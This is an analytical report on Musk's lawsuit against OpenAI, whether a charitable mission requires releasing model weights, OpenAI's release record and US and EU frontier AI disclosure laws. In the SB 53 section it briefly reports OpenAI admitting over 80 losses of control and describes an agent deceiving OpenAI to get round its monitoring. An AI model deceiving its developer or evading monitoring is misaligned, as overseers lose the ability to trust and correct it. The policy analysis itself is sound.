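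She did, however, agree with Musk that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm", Local News Matters reported, and she offered to bring forward the trial of the charitable claim.

Some commentators took the toss-up to be about Musk's right to sue. In *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, the journalist Lovely wrote that the judge had found Musk's standing uncertain and would otherwise have considered an injunction justified. A forum post about these readings, *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin calling the standing issue "a slightly boring technical legal question".

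But Gonzalez Rogers had accepted Musk's standing as a settlor, at least at that stage, in a footnote that she quoted again in January 2026. She doubted whether a trust existed at all. That is a much more serious problem for the case than standing, because without a trust Musk's gifts would have created no duty for OpenAI to breach, whoever sued. Lovely also quotes her as writing that "if a trust was created", the balance of fairness would favour Musk in the event of a breach, but Musk had not yet proved that there was a trust.

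### The January 2026 order

OpenAI then asked for judgment without a trial. It argued that Musk had no standing to bring the trust claim and no evidence of a specific trust purpose.

OpenAI (2025) argued in its motion that Musk "did not make the cash donations to OpenAI on which his claim rests". Musk first gave through YC.org, a charity that received money for OpenAI until OpenAI obtained its own tax exemption. He later used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor takes a tax deduction immediately and later recommends where the money should go, but the sponsor owns the money and need not follow the recommendation.

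OpenAI relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 appeals court decision against a donor who sued over the fees on his donor-advised fund account. Judge Gonzalez Rogers found that case different because Pinkert never had a right to advise on the fees, while Musk had used his right to advise when he directed money to OpenAI. Musk was also suing the charity that received the gift, not the fund. She reasoned that many charitable trusts would become harder to enforce if donors lost standing by giving through an intermediary.

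This part of her decision could matter to many donors besides Musk, since these funds are a common way to make large gifts. But it is one trial judge's view of who the US Constitution allows to sue in federal court, and other courts do not have to follow it.

OpenAI argued that Musk's donations had no purpose beyond supporting its general mission. Gonzalez Rogers answered that a donor does not have to add special conditions when a gift already matches what the charity does. For example, a gift to a research hospital for medical research can create a trust, even though that research is already part of the hospital's work. In her view, so can a gift made on condition that a nonprofit, open-source organisation remain nonprofit and open-source.

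The comparison is imperfect because a hospital also treats patients and trains doctors, so a gift for "medical research" is limited to one of its activities, whereas a condition that OpenAI remain what it already was does not single out any activity. If courts readily inferred such a condition, nearly every gift to a charity with a clear mission could become a trust. The judge avoided that result by leaving the facts to a trial. She found a genuine dispute about whether Musk had attached the two terms, citing his own deposition as the evidence for his side.

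At this stage, a judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the party resisting the motion. Gonzalez Rogers therefore decided only that a reasonable jury could believe Musk about the open-source term, not that he was right.

### The trial and the verdict

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and covered only three claims: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit unfairly at someone else's expense), and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. Gonzalez Rogers had split it into liability and remedies phases and limited the jury to an advisory role, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*.

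Musk's lawyers emphasised profit more than secrecy. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that his lead lawyer, Steven Molo, repeated the line "You can't steal a charity" and compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. The comparison is about who benefits from a charity's assets. The complaint about closed models is closer to objecting that a museum keeps its Picassos but forbids visitors to photograph them. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI and stopped funding it when they refused.

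The nine jurors heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. On 18 May they reached a unanimous verdict in less than two hours. They answered only the questions about the time limits, which came before any question about the alleged breach on the verdict form.

The time limit for filing the trust claim was three years. Musk filed the case in August 2024, so he was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the breach before August 2021. The limit for unjust enrichment was two years, so the cut-off for that claim was August 2022. Musk said the breach was not complete, or he was not aware of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit company in 2019. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the new company's terms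 in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019.

Musk's timing was even worse for the open-source term than for the nonprofit term. On the nonprofit term, he could argue that OpenAI became a for-profit business gradually and hid how far it had gone. But in September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had exclusively licensed GPT-3, he wrote publicly that this "does seem like the opposite of open". A claim about openness alone would probably have expired in September 2023, three years after that comment and almost a year before he filed.

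Gonzalez Rogers did not have to follow the advisory verdict, but she accepted it immediately. The Decoder reported that she saw substantial evidence for it. She was still due to rule in writing, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

### What the verdict left undecided

The jury made no finding on any of these points:

- whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust
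- whether open source or nonprofit status was a term of the gifts
- whether OpenAI broke either term
- whether Musk's own conduct, including his efforts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival, should have defeated his claims
- whether Microsoft knowingly helped with a breach

Both sides overstated the result. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called it "substantive" and told reporters the jury had found Musk's account to be "stories, not facts". The jury had rejected only Musk's account of when he discovered the breach, and did not consider the rest. Musk wrote on X that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" and that only the date was in question, but no court has found that they did so.

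The verdict also leaves other donors free to sue. Musk's delay in suing would not defeat a claim by someone who gave OpenAI money on written terms in 2024. Donors from OpenAI's early years would face much the same deadlines as Musk did, unless they could persuade a court that each model OpenAI withholds is a new breach with its own time limit.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. A party in federal court usually cannot appeal until the judge has resolved every claim in the case, and Musk had other claims pending. Molo therefore planned to ask for permission to appeal early, according to Local News Matters. An appeal would first concern the time limits. Appeals courts seldom overturn a finding about what someone knew and when, and even a successful appeal would probably lead only to a new hearing on the trust claim.

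The remaining claims, which concern competition and do not depend on any promise of openness, were still active in the summer. Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk had won an order that could lead to a hearing on the claims, although the judge had been sceptical of them. Readers can check the court's docket, number 4:24-cv-04722, for a final judgment or a notice of appeal, since a party can announce an appeal long before filing one.

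### Whether a win would have opened the models

Musk sought money from OpenAI, and his damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed $134 billion of the company's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what Musk had given. Musk also asked the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. None of these remedies would have required OpenAI to publish a model's weights.

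Musk would not have kept the money either. He had asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit, and in April 2026 Gonzalez Rogers ordered him to file a binding waiver of any award to himself, his company xAI or any fund he controlled, according to MLex's *Musk ordered by US judge to file pledge to not benefit* (2026). Winning all the damages he sought would have made the nonprofit much richer, but it would not have made OpenAI's models any more open.

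A court can order a trustee to carry out the terms of a trust, so Musk could in principle have asked for publication. But his $38 million was about 29 per cent of the $130.5 million OpenAI raised from donors, and a term attached to his gifts would not automatically cover technology that other people had paid for. The company had trained its most valuable models after his last payment, largely with investors' money. The judge would also have had to decide what "open source" required for each model, without a written definition from either side.

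Undoing the for-profit structure might have promoted openness indirectly. OpenAI's witness testified that in 2019 OpenAI moved "substantially all" of the intellectual property developed at the nonprofit, and all the nonprofit's employees, to the for-profit company. Returning that property would have given the nonprofit only its early technology, and OpenAI published the full weights of GPT-2, its best-known model from that period, before the end of 2019. The court could have ordered the return of GPT-4 and its successors only by treating them as products of the transferred property. Even then, the nonprofit's directors would have decided whether to publish them.

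### The nonprofits' suit of November 2026

Public Citizen and other nonprofits have since tried a different legal route with a very different aim, asking a court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

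The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices, as Bonta did in his own suit four days later. They do not need to be donors, but to have standing under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. The California Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time and other resources to respond to a threat to its mission. An advocacy group may therefore have standing under this law even though it would have none to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose.

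A victory in this suit would make new models less available. A court that accepted that developing a model endangers the public would be very unlikely to order the developer to publish the weights. The plaintiffs in this suit and in Musk's case are both trying to hold OpenAI to the public interest, but they disagree about whether the public would be better off having the technology.

### Writing openness into a gift

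A donor who wants a laboratory to publish its models should put the terms in a document that both sides sign before the donor gives any money. Musk spent years in litigation over terms that could have been set out on one page. The table compares wording that would be hard to enforce with wording a judge could apply.

| Point | Hard to enforce | Easier to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "To support the laboratory's open research" | "In trust, solely to train and publish the model described in Schedule A" |
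| What to release | "Open source technology" | "The final weights, the training code and a technical report, under the licence in Schedule B" |
| Deadline | "When applicable" | "Within 60 days after training ends" |
| Safety | "Unless release would be unsafe" | "The reviewer named below may delay release for up to six months at a time, giving written reasons" |
| Transfers | No term | "The laboratory may not sell or exclusively license the model unless the recipient accepts these terms in writing" |
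| Breach | No term | "The donor may sue to enforce these terms, and unspent money passes to the charity named below" |

The safety term in the gift agreement needs the most thought. Without an exception for unsafe releases, the laboratory may refuse the gift or a court may hesitate to enforce the promise to release. If the laboratory alone decides what is unsafe, it can use the exception to avoid releasing anything. Letting an outside reviewer delay a release for a limited time is a compromise both sides can accept, though a donor might reasonably let the reviewer block a release permanently if the model turned out to be dangerous enough.

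The last term follows *L.B. Research*, in which the money would have passed to another medical school if the university did not meet the conditions. Gonzalez Rogers pointed this out in response to OpenAI's argument that the donor would have got its money back. Sending the money to another charity is also safer for tax purposes, because a donor who can reclaim a gift may lose the deduction for it.

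A donor who gives through a donor-advised fund should ask the sponsor to make the grant under the same written terms and to state in the agreement that the donor may enforce them. Musk kept his standing to sue without such a clause, but only after a dispute that another court might have decided differently.

Few donors pay for a whole model. Someone who contributes $8 million to a $40 million training run should make sure that the laboratory's promise covers the finished model, not just the fifth of the work that the donation funds, and that neither the other funders nor the company supplying the computers can veto a release. The donor can also pay in instalments, with the last due only after publication, because withholding money may persuade a laboratory faster than a lawsuit would.

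Finally, the agreement should require the laboratory to report in writing each year on what it has released and what it has withheld. The report helps a donor notice a breach early, but a donor who learns from it that the laboratory has missed a deadline should assume that the three years to sue have begun, even if the laboratory promises to publish soon.

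## Whether a mission to benefit humanity calls for release

Musk tried to prove that OpenAI had promised him it would make its technology open source. A critic who received no such promise can still appeal to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and argue that OpenAI has to publish its technology because secrecy keeps the benefits from most people. The same reasoning could apply to any nonprofit laboratory with a broad public purpose.

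### The missing premise

Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. OpenAI must ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.
2. Publishing OpenAI's technology would benefit humanity.
3. Therefore, OpenAI must publish its technology.

Even if OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity and publishing its technology would do so, it does not follow that OpenAI must publish. Running a free chatbot or paying for medical research would also benefit humanity, and nobody infers that OpenAI must do every such thing. The critic has to add that publishing is the best way to benefit people, or that OpenAI cannot fulfil its mission without publishing.

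A critic who claims that publishing a model is the best way to benefit humanity needs evidence about that particular model, because releasing a speech-recognition program would have very different effects from releasing a model that can break into computers. Even good evidence might not be enough in court, given the discretion a charity's directors have.

A critic who claims that publishing is necessary has to show that free access, low prices and grants would not be enough. That is difficult for most products but easier for some research. If a laboratory discovers a reliable test for dangerous behaviour in AI models, other laboratories can use it only if they know how it works, so keeping it secret would prevent most of its benefit.

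The mission is also about AGI, not everything OpenAI makes. Someone who argues that the mission calls for releasing GPT-4's weights has to explain how publishing an older and weaker model would help AGI benefit everyone.

### Sharing the benefits without the science

OpenAI's founders discussed this problem within weeks of the launch. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted emailed Musk about interviews in which he and others had praised open-source AI. The sender warned that openness would not solve the safety problem and might make AI more dangerous, and linked to a blog post making that case. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the exchange that followed.

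Ilya Sutskever replied that the post was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes vastly more capable very quickly. He argued that if this can happen, and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything makes it easier for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, he wrote, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

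A charity that develops a vaccine could publish the recipe, or it could keep the recipe secret and give everyone doses. Either might fulfil a mission to protect people from the disease, but people who receive only doses depend on the charity to keep supplying them.

In March 2024, in reply to an earlier lawsuit by Musk, OpenAI (2024) cited the email as proof that he "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The email is good evidence of that, and messages from 2015 also support it. In June, Altman proposed an ongoing conversation about which work to open-source and which not to, and Musk replied "Agree on all". In November, Altman planned to write into the bylaws that the board must consent to the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. These messages came before the founding certificate, so they also make it more likely that "when applicable" allowed OpenAI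 to withhold technology for safety reasons.

The email does not justify every model that OpenAI later kept closed, because Sutskever's reason was safety, not revenue, and he expected OpenAI to become less open gradually. In the body of its 2024 post, OpenAI omitted the end of his sentence, which called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term, to help recruitment. The omitted words help Musk's case a little by confirming that OpenAI intended to be very open at first. They also suggest that Sutskever valued openness as a way to attract researchers, not as a duty to the public.

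Brockman made a more demanding promise two months later. When a fact-checker at Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted an answer saying that it was for now but might later hold back a dangerous technology. He added that in every case OpenAI would give away "all the benefits of all of our research". Musk approved the draft.

OpenAI has a free version of ChatGPT, but it charges for much of its service and has promised investors a share of its profits. A critic can therefore accept Sutskever's distinction and still object that OpenAI has not shared the benefits as widely as it said it would. The natural remedy would be cheaper access or larger grants, which don't require publishing a model.

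### The case for release

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal workings, retrain it, and repeat an experiment years later. Those with paid access see only the model's output, and the developer may change or withdraw the model before they finish. A developer's own staff can run the same tests as researchers who have the weights, but they have reasons to overlook bad results.

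Outsiders can also adapt open models to needs that the developer would never have served. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on their phones. They have no signal in the fields, so they couldn't use a chatbot that runs on a company's servers there.

If only one company offers access to a model, it may also be unable to serve everyone who wants to use it. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it lacked enough computing power, according to Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights that month, which would let other organisations run it on their own machines.

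The most ambitious argument for release is that it spreads power. In his 2016 draft for Wired, Brockman suggested that if many AI agents had similar capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. Supporters of open weights still worry about a few companies controlling the technology. In July 2026, dozens of technology companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open models, which they said make advanced AI "more accessible, adaptable and widely available", as ChinaTechNews reported in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). The signatories had a stake in the outcome. Nvidia, which organised the letter, sells the chips that people need to run the models.

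The need for chips also weakens the argument. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that runs on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below the leader on a general index of ability. Developers in Mozilla's survey named the cost of computing more often than any other difficulty, at 27 per cent. Open weights take power away from a model's developer, but much of it may go to cloud companies and governments instead of ordinary people. For someone with an old phone and an internet connection, a free chatbot may be more useful than the weights of the model behind it. OpenAI said in 2024 that hundreds of millions of people used its free chatbot every day.

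### The case against release

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close abusers' accounts. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that the developer loses that control once it publishes the weights. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) says users can often remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, although it calls for the United States to develop more open-weight models. If someone discovers a serious danger later, the developer can only publish a warning.

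The danger of releasing a model depends on what it can do. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI at first limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Releasing the model's weights openly would have permanently given everyone the same capabilities.

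Publishing a model also helps the developer's rivals. Competition can benefit the public by lowering prices, but it may also push laboratories to hurry. A developer that gives away its best model may also be unable to pay for the next one or for safety research. These concerns are legitimate, though a developer has an interest in exaggerating them.

Withholding a model protects the public only until someone else publishes a similar one. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Mozilla puts the general gap at about four months. A delay of a few months can be valuable if software companies use it to repair the flaws a new model can find, but if nobody prepares, it only postpones the harm.

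Some people also have a claim to restrict what others do with a technology. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Unrestricted release might benefit more people but harm those whose voices were used to build the models.

### How directors could breach their duty by releasing

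If a nonprofit's mission is to benefit humanity, publishing a dangerous model can violate it as much as withholding a safe one. Suppose the directors of a charitable laboratory value the benefit of publishing a safe model at 100 units and the net harm of publishing a dangerous one at 1,000. They think there is a 5 per cent chance that their new model is dangerous. Publishing it today has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, which is better than never publishing it. But if six months of testing would show for certain whether the model is safe, and the delay reduces the benefit by a tenth, then waiting and publishing only if the model is safe has an expected value of 0.95 × 90 = 85.5.

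In this example, the directors should wait even though they expect publication to do more good than harm, because they can publish the model later but cannot withdraw it. If an equally dangerous model were already public, publishing theirs would add little harm. Publishing today would then be worth almost 95, and the tests would not justify the delay. Real directors cannot measure benefits and harms this precisely, but they can ask their staff the same questions.

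The Delaware case of *Oberly v. Kirby* bars directors from actions that clearly threaten a charity's goals, whether they are releasing a technology or withholding it. If a nonprofit laboratory's tests showed that its model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and the directors posted the weights without reading the results, an attorney general would have good grounds to sue them. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's safety committee could block such a release.

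A charity's directors also have to consider the licensing revenue they would give up by releasing a model. If a company would pay $50 million to license it, the laboratory could spend that money on its mission. The directors may still decide to publish the weights for free, since giving things away can serve a charity's purpose, but they should be able to explain why the public would gain more from the weights than from the work the $50 million would fund.

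### OpenAI's release record

OpenAI first withheld a major model in February 2019, when it was still known only as a nonprofit and about a month before it announced its capped-profit company. It described the language model GPT-2 but published only a small version, citing the risk that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

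Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, identify the staged release of GPT-2 as the moment when the "open" in OpenAI "began to read differently". But OpenAI did finish the release, and the delay gave it time to look for harm. The staged release fits the 2015 promise to seek to open source technology better than OpenAI's handling of GPT-3, when it sold access to the model in 2020 and never published the weights.

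By 2023 OpenAI was withholding information about its models as well as their weights. Its technical report on GPT-4, published that March, included test results but omitted the model's size, design, training data and the computing power used to train it. OpenAI gave two reasons, competition and safety. Only the safety reason had appeared in Sutskever's 2016 email. When the report came out, Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in its early years and that open-sourcing very powerful AI would be unwise.

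Altman took a different view in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek impressed the industry with a cheap and capable open model. He wrote in an online question-and-answer session that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that changing the policy was not its highest priority. Altman was talking about strategy, though the remark is sometimes treated as a confession that OpenAI had broken a duty.

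OpenAI published two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Altman presented them as part of the company's mission, free to all and "for wide benefit". Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI kept secret the training data and methods behind its most advanced models, including GPT-5, which it released two days later without the weights.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers tried to estimate the most harm someone could do with it. They retrained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and found that it still performed worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. This is more useful evidence than a test of the model's ordinary behaviour, because users can remove its safeguards. However, OpenAI was judging its own product.

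In October 2025 OpenAI announced two more open-weight models in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, which sort content by rules the user writes. It published them the day after Delaware's attorney general said she would not object to the recapitalisation. OpenAI did not repeat the worst-case tests, because it had adapted the new models from gpt-oss without adding any data on biology or cybersecurity.

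OpenAI's most capable models have stayed closed since then. Its list of releases from late September to early November 2026 includes several versions of GPT-6, none described as open-weight.

OpenAI's public position in 2026 was also mixed. In July Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called a dystopia. But the company signed the industry's letter defending open weights (TechRadar, *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*). It joined a few days after the original signatories, when its absence had already attracted attention, according to Masnick's *open weights* (2026).

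OpenAI has cited its mission to justify both publishing gpt-oss and refusing to open-source AGI. The two positions are consistent if gpt-oss was safe to publish and AGI would not be. But because the mission can support either choice, a judge could not determine from it alone whether OpenAI had to release a particular model. The judge would need evidence about that model's risks and benefits, and about the directors' reasons for keeping it closed.

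### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In one of the clearest cases of withholding research for the public's benefit, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have restricted access to their findings about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and are not publishing their methods. Each company found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They told the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and announced the discoveries on 5 December 2026 in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published.

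The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so programmers cannot fix them by correcting the code. People have to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers. It relies on different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. If they published details of the weaknesses now, attackers could use them against everyone who had not yet moved.

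This is a much better reason for secrecy than a general fear of misuse, because the companies can identify the harm, who is at risk and what they should do about it. The need for secrecy should also shrink as more systems move to the new standards.

Outsiders, however, must take a great deal on trust. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or promise to publish the details once the move to new standards is complete. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. But on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) had called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information,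 while a joint statement it issued with two other agencies that day found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

The companies defended looking for such weaknesses by arguing that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Secrecy also offers limited protection, because an adversary may find the weaknesses before everyone has moved.

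The companies withheld findings, which are different from weights, but if either company published the model that found the weaknesses, other people could use it to find them again. Both companies have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop those models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The companies' legal form does not explain the decision. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation without a nonprofit parent, but both made the same choice for the same reasons.

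### Release practices across legal forms

Two American charities have drawn opposite conclusions about openness. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a 501(c)(3) organisation in Berkeley, California, studies the danger that advanced AI could escape human control. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new results private unless it specifically decided to publish them. It feared that some results would help others build more powerful AI, and it wanted its researchers to explore ideas without having to ask at each step whether they were safe to share.

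The Allen Institute for AI, also a 501(c)(3) organisation, publishes its language models in full so that other scientists can study how a model comes to behave as it does. Its research depends on openness in a way that MIRI's did not, and this would be true whatever exempt purpose the Allen Institute had claimed in its application to the IRS.

The table compares them with four other developers.

| Developer | Legal form | Practice |
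|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 501(c)(3) charity | Private by default from 2018 |
| Allen Institute for AI | 501(c)(3) charity | Weights, code and data |
| Swiss national model | Public consortium | Weights, code and data |
| OpenAI Group | PBC controlled by a nonprofit | Some open weights; best models closed |
| Anthropic | PBC | No open-weight models as of July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | For-profit company | Open weights for its leading model, Kimi K3 |

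MIRI's policy shows that charities do not always publish their research, and Moonshot released its best model without having a charitable mission. Companies account for much of the open-weight AI that people use. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, had open weights. Seven of the eight came from China, where the leading developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

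A company can publish weights for purely commercial reasons. Krywko suggests that Moonshot could spread K3 far more widely than its own computers allow by letting other companies run it, and so compete with American rivals that keep their weights private. A company with that motive may stop publishing when doing so is no longer profitable, and may publish less than a research charity would. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

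The comparison cannot show whether charities publish more often than companies on average, because the six developers were chosen for their differences and are not a representative sample. They also do different work. MIRI, for example, mainly did mathematical and theoretical research and had no leading language model to release. A fair test would compare many laboratories with similar budgets and models, but there are too few large nonprofit developers for that.

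An organisation's practice does not prove what the law permits or requires. MIRI has kept its tax exemption, but this does not mean that the IRS examined and approved its policy. Similarly, the Allen Institute's openness is not evidence that the law required it.

Even OpenAI's own history, in which the same organisation has worked under three structures, cannot isolate the effect of legal form, because its models became far more capable and its competitors changed over the same years. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as a nonprofit, finished releasing it after creating the capped-profit company, and published gpt-oss-safeguard in the week of the recapitalisation.

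## Laws, grants and licences that do require technical disclosure

Some laws, grants and licences require AI developers to disclose technical information. Whether they apply depends on what a developer trains, sells, signs or copies, and nearly all apply equally to charities and companies. The broadest are the California, New York, Illinois and European Union laws on powerful AI models, none of which requires a developer to publish a model's weights.

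### Who the state laws cover

California's SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), later fine-tuning also counts toward this total. The law places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

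New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. New York's legislature first defined large developers by computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth. The New York law does not cover organisations that only host other people's models or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

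Nonprofits get no exemption in any of the three states. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines "person" to include any "nongovernmental organization", and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same words. California's SB 53 leaves "person" undefined but makes no exception for charities. New York does exempt academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. Most of these institutions are charities, but the exemption depends on accreditation, so an unaccredited charitable laboratory in Brooklyn would not qualify.

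A developer's revenue is counted together with that of its affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer or whom the developer controls. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, so if the Foundation trained a frontier model itself, the company's sales would make it a large developer, even though the Foundation's own revenue in 2024 was less than $1 million.

### What developers must disclose in the three states

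A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. The report must give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

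A large developer must also publish a safety framework that describes how it tests for these risks and what it does about them. It must then follow that framework, so the attorney general can enforce what would otherwise be voluntary promises. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A developer may rewrite its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. OpenAI's directors faced no such requirement when they amended the nonprofit's purpose in 2020.

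Developers give other information only to officials. Large developers must send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The three states exempt these reports from their public records laws.

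SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control, such as the more than 80 that OpenAI has admitted to, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring might count if the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The California Attorney General did not cite SB 53 in the caption of his November complaint against OpenAI.

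From 2028, Illinois will also require a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor can see unredacted documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit, which might include the model. The developer can require the auditor to work on site, copy nothing and keep what it learns confidential.

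New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. New York's registration is open and the deadline is 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The New York office that runs the registry may add publication requirements by regulation.

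Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and these apply only to large developers. A smaller laboratory that trained a frontier model on donated computers would still have to publish the basic report, but the acts set no fine for failing to do so and do not expressly provide for a court order to publish. An attorney general who wanted such an order would probably have to rely on a more general law, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices.

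### Why "transparency" does not mean access

These statutes require developers to disclose how they identify, evaluate and manage risks, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). They do not create a right to the model itself, though people often read "transparency" that way. A carmaker can similarly publish crash-test results without handing over its designs.

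The statutes are written on the assumption that developers will keep many weights secret. Developers must describe in a safety framework how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and they must report any unauthorised access to weights that leads to a death. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a frontier model, which means making the model available to others for use, modification or copying. Posting the weights online therefore requires a report, but using the model only internally does not.

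### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act (2024) covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not they charge for it. It therefore applies to an American charity that offers its model to Europeans. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. The Act excludes models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, whatever the developer's legal form.

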